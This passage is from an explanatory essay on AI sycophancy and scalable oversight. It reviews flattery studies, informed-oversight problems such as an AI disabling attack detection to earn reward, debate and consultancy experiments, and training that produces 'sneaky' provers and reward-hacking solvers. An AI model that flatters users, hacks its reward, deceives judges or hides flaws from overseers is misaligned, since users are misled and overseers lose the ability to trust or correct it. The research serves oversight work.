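Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed how far flattery moved their judgments. Flattery worked better on people who saw the adviser as objective. Warning overseers that a machine wrote the text therefore protects them little, and they are more vulnerable if they believe the machine is neutral.

The live experiment resembles the A/B test that OpenAI ran before launching the update. Both compared how happy two groups of people were with different versions of a chatbot. A company that looked only at rated quality and willingness to return would have released the flattering version. Cheng and colleagues saw the harm because they also measured the effect on people's judgment, which thumbs-up clicks don't record.

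Their experiments are weaker evidence on whether the flattered participants were mistaken. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict provides a rough standard. The real conflicts had no verdict, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may well have been right. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the difference between them could also come partly from the candid chatbot making people doubt themselves too much. The experiments also recorded what participants said they intended to do, not whether they later apologized or stayed silent.

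Cheng and colleagues found the effect across people with different personalities, demographics and attitudes to AI. If flattery works on most people, training on clicks can teach a chatbot to flatter even if it can't tell which users are gullible.

None of this evidence directly shows how much training on clicks adds. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, Anthropic observed ratings without varying the training, and OpenAI changed several things at once. A company could measure the effect by training two models that differ only in whether they use a click signal, assigning them to users at random, and asking the same users for a second rating some weeks later. It would also need a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the users' opinion, because those giving a second rating would include people who still believed in their conspiracies.

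### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

Earlier tests of sycophancy mainly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model endorses the user's actions, which covers most requests for personal advice. They put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. They endorsed 47 percent of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the asker's plan considerably more often than people, who did so 39 percent of the time.

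The human rate on those posts was zero because the researchers had selected posts whose writers the forum judged to be wrong, and a forum of mostly American strangers isn't a definitive authority on how to treat one's family. Even so, models that side with the writer in half of such cases clearly tend to avoid telling people they are wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies whose models were in the study commented on it directly.

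Anthropic said in its summary of the Claude study that sycophantic behavior had declined across generations of its models, but it gave no figures. In the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Both trends can be true. Users may have begun to confide more, or the mix of people who rate conversations may have changed. Better models also make fewer obvious mistakes for people to complain about, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

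A model's score on single questions can therefore improve while problems develop in long conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. For a similar reason, standard tests missed the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

Outsiders would also need to know how much weight users' ratings carry in training. OpenAI disclosed that it had used these ratings as a reward for the April update only after the update failed, and it didn't disclose their weight. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in training chatbots generally, alongside artificial examples generated from written principles. They don't say whether developers train preference models on thumbs-up clicks, only that doing so could create bad incentives.

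Researchers outside the companies can't easily check any of this. Anthropic points out that they have to rely on analyses that answer the laboratories' own questions, or on public collections of conversations that skew toward casual use. Anthropic has since let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data. Such access could show whether the pattern in the ratings holds up, but testing how the ratings affect a model would also require control over its training.

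## Approving the explanation in place of the act

Overseers of complex work often can't understand what they are rating, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel can at least understand its advice. Suppose the board of a furniture company asks an AI whether to buy a smaller rival for $400 million. The AI reads 200,000 contracts, invoices and emails overnight and recommends the purchase. The directors can't repeat that work, and they won't know for years whether the purchase succeeded. So they ask the AI to explain its recommendation, and they judge the explanation.

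The directors could treat the explanation as a hint that helps them study the merger before they rate it. They could treat it as a substitute, rating the argument and giving the merger the same rating. Or they could adopt a refusal rule and give a low rating to any act they can't understand, however promising it looks.

| Design | What the directors rate | How the AI could score well with a bad merger |
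|---|---|---|
| Hint | The merger, after studying it with the explanation's help | Direct them to the favorable documents |
| Substitute | The explanation | Argue better than the merger deserves |
| Refusal rule | The merger, with a low rating if they can't follow the reasons | Make them feel that they understand it |

The refusal rule also favors a mediocre deal with a simple rationale over an excellent one with a complicated rationale. The hint is the most modest design, and it resembles the MONA paper's suggestion that explanations could make single-step hacks easier to catch.

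### What the AI knows and the overseer doesn't

Christiano calls the underlying difficulty the problem of informed oversight. To reward an AI correctly, an overseer must be able to find out everything the AI knows about how good its act is. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates Christiano's plagiarism example. An AI has to write an original critical essay and can consult a large library. The overseer has time to look at only a few of the books, so an essay copied from an obscure one may be rewarded as highly as an original. The AI knows that it copied, but the overseer can't tell from the essay. Christiano noted that an overseer can sometimes check which works an AI consulted, but not which ones it memorized in training.

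A smarter overseer doesn't necessarily solve this. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes a strong agent B that gives a weaker agent A a reward B(*y*) for its action *y*. B wants A to maximize the action's true value, U(*y*). The reward works if B(*y*) is as good an estimate of U(*y*) as A could make. But A may have had thoughts while choosing *y* that B never had. Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and shows B only some of the squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions mostly differ from A's, so it can't tell whether A's squares are part of a complete solution.

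An explanation solves this case because A can show B the finished grid. It helps much less in another of jessicat's examples, where A has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. B can't tell a clean picture from one with a hidden message, and A has nothing like the grid to prove that a message is absent. The merger involves both kinds of claim. The AI can produce leases to support a claim that the companies have overlapping warehouses, but it can't as easily show that the rival has no undisclosed debts.

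*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem. Designers train a model to predict what cameras will show, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering, but the footage it predicts looks fine.

### Why not reject whatever the overseer can't follow?

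In an online discussion about designing rewards, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. This would limit the AI to the overseer's level, but Christiano's amplification program was supposed to raise that level later. If that didn't work, Dai suggested, the AI could explain its action and the overseer could use the explanation as a hint.

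Christiano answered that some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. The furniture company's AI might recommend the rival because its accounts resemble those of thousands of companies that turned out to be good purchases, in ways nobody has put into words. A refusal rule excludes such a recommendation. Amplification might eventually let the overseer understand it, but by then a more capable AI would have found other actions with even more obscure reasons. Christiano described the same choice to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, using the example of an AI that designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with a physics argument people can't understand. People can approve the design and see what happens. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

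He had two objections to relying on explanations. First, an overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is *bad*, and an AI seeking approval has no reason to supply them. Another AI could supply them by arguing the opposite side, but the approach would then depend on whether such debates work. Second, an AI can learn from complicated regularities in its training data, and a hint may not be enough to convey what it learned.

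Dai replied that by "understand" he only meant that the overseer could see that an action was good. The explanation could simply be that the action works, and the overseer could check the results. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, because the results may only look good and the AI may know why. In his example, an AI meant to keep a network secure gets a reward whenever no attack seems to have occurred. It can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack.

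Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions we understand" has a clear meaning. Every action has consequences that people understand and others that they don't, and the overseer can't rule out the second kind. Dai suggested a more practical test, in which the overseer asks how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. Christiano replied that people who work out a sophisticated decision normally know why it works, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. Someone who receives the decision from an AI lacks that knowledge.

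But Christiano acknowledged that people also act because they believe similar things have worked before. He considered this reasoning too useful to give up, and accepted that it exposes even an approval-directed agent to the risk. Dai pointed out that a person working alone faces the risk too. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try many defenses, find one that silences the detector, and conclude that this defense stops attacks.

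Dai seems right that the problem doesn't begin with AI. An AI makes it worse mainly because it can try far more defenses than a person can, so it is more likely to find one that fools the detector. The refusal rule remains the safest of the designs, but how much is lost by following it depends on competition. A board that turns down one puzzling merger loses little, since other companies are for sale. But if its competitors follow advice they don't understand and prosper for ten years, the board will find the rule hard to keep.

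### Paying for bad news

One way to get unfavorable hints is to reward the AI for giving them. Christiano had considered giving the AI a bonus for an informative explanation, on top of the overseer's rating of the act. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that the two rewards can conflict. If a good explanation would lower the rating, the AI gets more reward by withholding it, or by choosing an act that is easy to explain over one that is good.

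In Saunders's remedy, the overseer rates the act *before* reading the explanation, using whatever the overseer has learned from earlier explanations. The bonus then rewards only information that is new to the overseer. Suppose the merger looks worth 0.8 to the directors, but would look worth 0.3 if they knew the rival's largest customer was about to leave. The bonus for telling them is 0.2.

| When the directors rate the merger | AI's reward if it conceals the problem | AI's reward if it discloses the problem |
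|---|---|---|
| After the explanation | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Before the explanation, the first time | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Before the explanation, once they know to check for departing customers | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The AI gets the most reward by exposing the flaw in its own proposal. The directors can still decline the merger after reading about the customer, and next time they will look for the problem themselves. Saunders treats each proposal as a separate episode, so the AI gains nothing by saving its disclosures for later.

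Saunders mentions three limits of the scheme. First, the lessons have to generalize. If each bad merger is bad in its own way, learning about one doesn't help the directors with the next. Second, the AI gets only one reward for each type of disclosure, which makes explaining hard to learn. Third, there may be a period when the AI can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well enough. Another limit is that somebody has to decide whether a disclosure is informative. If the directors couldn't check, an AI could earn the bonus by reporting an alarming but imaginary flaw.

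In his earlier proposal, the overseer compares the essay with a few randomly chosen books and punishes any copying this reveals. Because the chance of detection is small, as with rare random reviews, the penalty must be huge so that an AI that knows it is copying expects a net loss.

An AI that isn't sure whether it has copied someone has worse incentives. Saunders expects it to write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that it might repeat one of them by accident. It would also prefer work in which copying is hard to detect. Similarly, a merger adviser that faced huge penalties for overlooking facts might favor companies that keep few records.

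Saunders also considers a general rule that forbids any act if some other explanation would make it look worse. This rule directly addresses Christiano's complaint about missing hints. But Saunders warns that if the overseer samples from all possible explanations, some of them could mislead the overseer into believing that safe acts are forbidden.

### When an explanation can stand in for an act

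An overseer can reasonably approve an explanation in place of an act if the explanation is faithful, includes everything that matters, and can be checked. The act also has to match the explanation, and nobody should have selected the explanation for its power to persuade. The merger example shows how hard these conditions are to meet.

A faithful explanation states the reasons that produced the recommendation. If the AI cites $30 million a year in warehouse savings, the directors can delete the savings from the files and ask again. If it still recommends the merger at the same price, it probably had other reasons. A participant in the discussion with Dai warned of an agent that searches for plans that serve its own goal, keeps those that also have an ordinary justification, and presents only the justification.

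An explanation doesn't always need to be faithful. People can check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it, and a complete, checkable argument for the merger would be just as good if the AI had other motives. But business arguments leave things out, and if the directors knew the AI's real reasons, they would know which omissions to worry about.

*Sam Marks's Shortform* identifies two hopes for work that trains models to report their own deception. The training might correct a model that would otherwise have lied. It might also create a separate channel for honest output, similar to the private reasoning in which models sometimes state that they are about to cheat. Such a channel would help the directors a great deal. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback mostly used their private reasoning to justify harmful advice, so privacy alone doesn't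 make a channel honest.

Completeness is harder to test than faithfulness, because the directors would have to notice something that isn't there. The explanation needs to include only the facts that would change their decision. The directors could have a second adviser look for reasons against the merger and reward it for each one that proves correct when checked. That may uncover the departing customer, but it won't uncover much if the AI's recommendation is based on the merger's resemblance to thousands of earlier deals. The honest explanation would then be that companies like this one tend to be good purchases, and the directors could only examine how often the AI had been right before. A good record would be evidence, provided the AI played no part in reporting the results.

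Checking has to take much less work than repeating the analysis. If ten of the explanation's 200 factual claims are false and the directors verify 20 at random, they have a 66 percent chance of catching at least one error. If only one is false, the chance is 10 percent, and that one might be the claim that justifies the price. The directors would do better to verify the claims the decision depends on and sample the rest. Some claims, such as a forecast that customers will accept higher prices, can't be verified until later. Other AI systems could help with the checking, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than the work of different people. A second copy of the adviser may overlook whatever the first one did. The paper, which is about using AI agents to do alignment research, also lists arguments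 that humans cannot evaluate among the obstacles.

The directors also have to make sure they are approving the right act. This is easy if they only want a yes or no. But if the AI then negotiates the purchase, a clause deep in a 300-page contract could make the company responsible for the rival's old lawsuits, even though the explanation never mentioned them. Lawyers can compare the contract with the explanation. The directors can also give the explanation to someone who hasn't seen the recommendation and ask what it supports. If it supports buying any of six companies equally well, it isn't a reason to buy the rival in particular.

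An explanation that appears to pass all these tests can still be unreliable if it was selected for persuasiveness. As with the descriptions that the simulated Hugh read, a search for approval can favor whatever exploits a weakness in the directors' judgment, even if the AI has no plan to deceive them. In another discussion, Dai applied this point to overseers who can inspect an AI's thoughts. These overseers might catch a plan to attack them, but training could instead favor thoughts that contain no such plan and concern an unrelated subject, yet happen to trigger an error in the overseers' evaluation.

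Reading the explanation more carefully doesn't help much, because the problem lies in how it was produced. The directors would have to ask the developers whether approval of explanations was part of the training reward. It was, by design, if the overseer approves the explanation in place of the act and training rewards that approval. The only way to avoid this is to use approval to help the board decide, but not to train the adviser. Developers could instead train the adviser on narrower findings, such as whether a cited lease exists or whether a reviewer found a material omission. These findings can be wrong too, but a false lease is harder to pass off than a weak argument. Experiments are needed to show how far explanations help or mislead real judges.

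### Supervising the process

An explanation written after the decision may have little to do with how the AI reached it. Developers could avoid this by building the AI to reach its decisions through steps people can follow. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by the research organization Ought, argues for this approach. Process-based systems break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise directly, whereas outcome-based systems learn whatever produces good final results. The essay gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't have launched a thousand such telescopes to see which designs worked, but they trusted this one because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

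Ought applies the distinction to a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser trains on returns and learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based one imitates decisions that a human supervisor judges good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. Like the MONA researchers, Ought prefers forecasts to results because an AI can game the results. It adds that people can't wait for outcomes in tasks such as predicting events decades ahead, so supervising the process may be the only practical way to use AI for them.

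For the merger, the AI might estimate the value of the warehouses, list customers who could leave, project the combined costs, and pass each result to the next step. If the recommendation comes from those results, the record of the steps is a faithful explanation, at least in outline. The steps are also easier to check than a finished argument, and the recommendation can't easily diverge from them.

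This faithfulness is fragile. Ought describes MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that seems to model the world, one that encodes its observations and one that predicts good moves. Because designers trained all three together to win, none has to do what its name suggests. If developers trained the merger adviser's steps together on the board's final approval, the step "list customers who could leave" might come to list only those whose departure wouldn't alarm anyone. Ought also concedes that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, so each step still contains some reasoning that nobody has supervised.

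Process supervision doesn't guarantee completeness either. A system following a plan with no step for old lawsuits won't find them, and a judgment based on resemblance to thousands of past deals may not divide into steps. Ought acknowledges that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones and performed much better. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay still found it plausible that limited human supervision would be better used to specify outcomes well than to improve complicated processes.

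Whether it avoids selection for persuasiveness depends on how the steps learn. Ought allows both demonstrations and feedback. Feedback can train a step to produce whatever wins its supervisor's approval, though a short list of customers leaves less room for rhetoric than a ten-page argument. Demonstrations are safer, but as with training the refund system to imitate its manager, the AI may never find the unusual deal that made it worth consulting.

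Ought also describes a compromise in which an adviser proposes several options that look about equally good to people in advance, and a predictor that nobody fully understands chooses among them by expected long-term results. The board could accept the choice without understanding it, because the directors would already have judged each of, say, five mergers acceptable on grounds they could check. The predictor might still choose a merger for a bad reason, but only from those five. This recovers some of the value lost under a strict refusal rule, but the board would still miss an excellent merger that the directors couldn't understand well enough to put on the list.

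## Experiments on people who judge an AI's arguments

An experiment called consultancy reproduces the position of the furniture company's directors, who read an AI's case for a merger and decide whether to accept it. An adviser who knows more than the judge argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, which is right half the time. The judge may ask questions and knows that the adviser could be lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same situation as the judge.

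The main alternative is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable advisers argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side usually wins.

### Advisers who have read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as advisers, to stand in for AI systems more capable than those of the time. The advisers, most of them students with experience of competitive debating, read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long. The judges had to choose between two answers to a hard question about the story, but they saw only the advisers' arguments and short excerpts from it that the software marked as genuine.

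*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same collection of questions, with language models as advisers. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story chose the most persuasive one. Both people and models acted as judges.

| Judges and advisers | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
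|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In consultancy, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving judges in 2023. Judges reached the right answer in 87 percent of the consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent of those where it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. GPT-4's weakness at deception may be why debate had no advantage over consultancy with that model. An overseer who tests consultancy with a weak adviser can easily conclude,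 mistakenly, that it is safe.

Michael and colleagues also read the sessions that judges got wrong. In 52 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge never extracted the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to produce that evidence. The most common fault in failed debates, found in 46 percent of them, was that the honest side overlooked something useful. More skillful advisers should make this mistake less often, but they would presumably also be better at hiding evidence.

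Judges also did worse in consultancy when their confidence was taken into account. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who puts 95 percent on the wrong answer scores about −4.3, and one who stops at once and says 50–50 scores −1. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, worse than the 50–50 answer, even though they picked the right answer 74 percent of the time. Most of the shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds, since these sessions lasted four rounds on average, but overconfidence also lowered their scores. Judges of human debates, which took 2.7 rounds on average, averaged −0.89.

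The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project and the group of advisers changed over time. But Khan and colleagues found the same 10-point gap with different advisers and judges.

### What happens as advisers become more persuasive

Suppose a judge in a consultancy accepts the adviser's answer with probability *a* when it is right and with probability *b* when it is wrong. Since each case occurs half the time,

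judge's accuracy = ½ × (1 + *a* − *b*)

adviser's success rate = ½ × (*a* + *b*).

If an adviser always succeeds, *a* = *b* = 1 and the judge's accuracy is 50 percent. Greater persuasive skill makes the judge more accurate only if it raises *a* more than *b*. If it raises *a* from 0.90 to 0.95 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.60, the adviser's success rate rises from 65 to 77.5 percent and the judge's accuracy falls from 75 to 67.5 percent.

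Khan and colleagues observed this with a model as judge. Consultants convinced the judge more often, and the judge became less accurate, as the selecting model was given more versions of an argument to choose from. Selection helped consultants more when they argued for a false answer. The researchers suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left them more room to improve at defending false ones.

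In debates, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Because only one side can win, greater skill on both sides doesn't push the judge toward accepting everything. Its effect on accuracy depends on whether the truth is easier to defend. In a tournament among 20 versions of four models, debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters.

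Debates and consultancies also differed when the researchers polled a model judge several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose by about 4 points in debates but fell slightly in consultancies. A majority vote reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if a one-sided argument misleads the judge the same way each time.

Judges did worse under both arrangements when advisers could argue but not quote verified excerpts. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The directors could settle a dispute about a lease by looking at it, but they couldn't settle a dispute about a forecast that way.

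### When the judge can see the whole problem

An opponent who reveals a hidden passage gives the judge information, which is different from helping the judge reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by testing nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the advisers saw. The advisers were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were three weaker models and a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

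Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. The researchers also had each judge answer without any advice, and debate improved on those results less consistently. When the article was hidden, debate helped all the judges except the weakest. When nothing was hidden, it gave the two mid-strength judges little or no benefit, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after watching copies of itself debate than it did alone. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly. Showing the judge the article worked better than any form of advice.

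Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because nobody would deploy an adviser that is wrong half the time. So they also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes. On the text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the adviser chose correctly 84 percent of the time. Judges were about as convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly.

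Suppose such a judge accepts 90 percent of the adviser's right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The judge will be correct in 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 77 percent of cases, but the judge's approval does not indicate whether an answer is good, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to receive it. Training on that approval would reinforce the adviser's mistakes along with its successes. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

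Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an opponent helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither model had to argue against its own assessment. The researchers tried five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. They used a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

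The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairings also treated the critic's opinion as evidence and checked less themselves. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

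An opponent therefore helps when it notices things the judge would miss and the judge then verifies them. The directors can't assume that either will happen. A second adviser that knows no more about mergers than they do will add little, and may make them feel that somebody else has done the checking. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The tasks were also programming problems and puzzles, which have definite answers. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing.

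### Newer models and people with opinions of their own

The people who judged answers about the science fiction stories had no prior opinion about them, whereas most boards considering a merger do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. The advisers knew more than the participants but had no hidden text to quote from.

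| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and consultancy made no real difference. This supports debate, but less firmly than the title suggests. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the 9-point difference between the final figures could easily be due to chance, and so could the amount by which the debate group finished above 50 percent. The debate group also started well below 50 percent, which left it more room to improve.

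People did much better in the earlier experiments with stories, possibly because the quotations were verified or because Khan and colleagues selected and trained their judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than consultancy, with human judges reaching 70.1 percent accuracy after debates.

Carro and colleagues also studied groups of people judging the same debate. Combining their separate verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Reading the debate made people more accurate, but discussing it afterwards brought no further improvement (63.0 percent before the discussion, 62.2 percent after). A board might therefore decide just as well by voting straight after hearing both sides.

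Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent after debates, which may be chance, and from 84 to 77 percent after consultancies, which probably isn't. Gemma 3, a small model, dropped from 72 to 48 percent after debates. A judge that already knows most of the answers has more correct answers to be talked out of by an adviser that defends a false one half the time. But GPT-5.2 started equally high and still improved, so high initial accuracy doesn't always lead to a decline.

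Unlike these studies, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people like a misleading adviser. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could move average belief substantially in either direction. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and afterwards they trusted AI more.

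Training on those ratings would have favored the wrong model. This result is worse for approval than those of the consultancy experiments, where judges were at least trying to find the truth and knew that the adviser might be lying. But a later correction reversed the effect on belief, which is some reason to think an opponent would have helped here too.

### Explanations that make advice easier to accept

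Experiments on AI advice that is meant to be correct show whether explanations help people when no one is trying to deceive them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people work on difficult questions by chatting with an unreliable model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. This suggests that a model can be useful despite its errors if people treat its advice as fallible.

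Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, with or without an explanation. On three sets of problems, the advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

In the earlier formula, the explanations raised both *a* and *b*. This is a problem when an overseer approves an explanation instead of the act itself, because a good explanation should help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. The study predates modern chatbots, whose explanations are far more fluent, but there is no obvious reason fluency would make people better at telling good advice from bad.

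In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 paid workers check factual claims with the help of either a search engine or a language model that gave a verdict and explained it. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages, especially where a mistake would have serious consequences.

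*Confirmation bias* (2025) connects this literature with consultancy, which it describes as potentially inducing automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In both lines of research, judges who hear no opposing side and can't look at the evidence directly tend to accept what they hear, and they accept more of it when the case is better presented. The directors could probably protect themselves most easily by reading some of the contracts before they read the AI's account of them.

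### Training a model to be checkable

All of these experiments use the adviser as it is, but developers could train it to give arguments that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model against one another over repeated rounds. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that it would accept. In each round, the verifier learned from new misleading solutions.

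During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had trained only with a small model as the verifier, and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's.

The method therefore produces both a clear explainer and a skilled deceiver, each trained to win approval from the same verifier. They turned out differently because the researchers knew which solutions were correct and could reward one prover for right answers and the other for wrong ones. When nobody knows the right answer, as with whether a merger is a good idea, developers can't tell which kind of prover they are training. They could still train the verifier on problems with known answers and hope that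 the helpful prover's habits carry over to other questions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model without using correct answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was right. In ordinary training, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. If the solver received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*.

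In ordinary training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the solver was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, much as the programming models had learned to mislead their raters. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy remained near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 percent with the critic against 72.6 without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Steady accuracy matters more than the 2-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

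This is some of the best evidence that an opponent can protect a judge while the adviser is learning to persuade. But the critic also earns its reward by persuading the judge. In early runs, the judge was biased toward long texts, so the critic's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. A board with such a critic would turn down almost every merger. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a length limit. This worked for limits up to 150 words, though they note that a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

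The researchers could see the problem because they had the correct answers to check against. On a task without known answers, a critic that wins nearly every time could be right or could be exploiting the judge.

### Whether the argument is the real reason

In most of these experiments, an adviser can succeed without giving the real reasons for its answer. A consultant told to defend an answer, right or wrong, has only one real reason for defending it, the experimenters' instruction, and the argument leaves that out. Human consultants deceived their judges 40 percent of the time. In those cases, the judges accepted explanations that were unfaithful by design, and nothing in the arguments reliably showed this.

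Debate tests whether an adviser's claims are true, but a claim can be true without having influenced the adviser. In the mathematics experiment, both the solver and the critic reasoned in private before writing anything for the judge. The judge ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning. This kind of training can make a model's answers more accurate without showing whether its written solution describes how it found them.

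That matters little for a complete mathematical solution but a good deal for a merger. In 2023, Michael and colleagues wrote that language models were already known to give misleading explanations of their own reasoning. Reading a model's private reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either, as the chatbots trained on user feedback showed.

The critics in these experiments could only read what the adviser had written and reply to it. A critic that could also rerun the adviser with a cited reason removed could expose an unfaithful explanation.

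## Whether manipulation is a decisive objection

Everyone in this debate accepts that an AI can win approval it hasn't earned, but they disagree about whether this rules out approval as a target for very capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks that a system much smarter than its overseers will defeat their judgment whatever help they have. Wei Dai considers the problem unsolved. Christiano thinks designers can manage it by keeping each overseer stronger than the system it trains.

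Much of the argument concerns amplification, Christiano's program for strengthening the overseer. Many copies of a weak but trustworthy agent divide up a question that none of them could answer alone. Developers train a new agent to do as well as the whole group, and copies of that agent form the next, stronger group. Each agent's overseer is therefore a team of copies of the previous agent.

### Judges who are not secure systems

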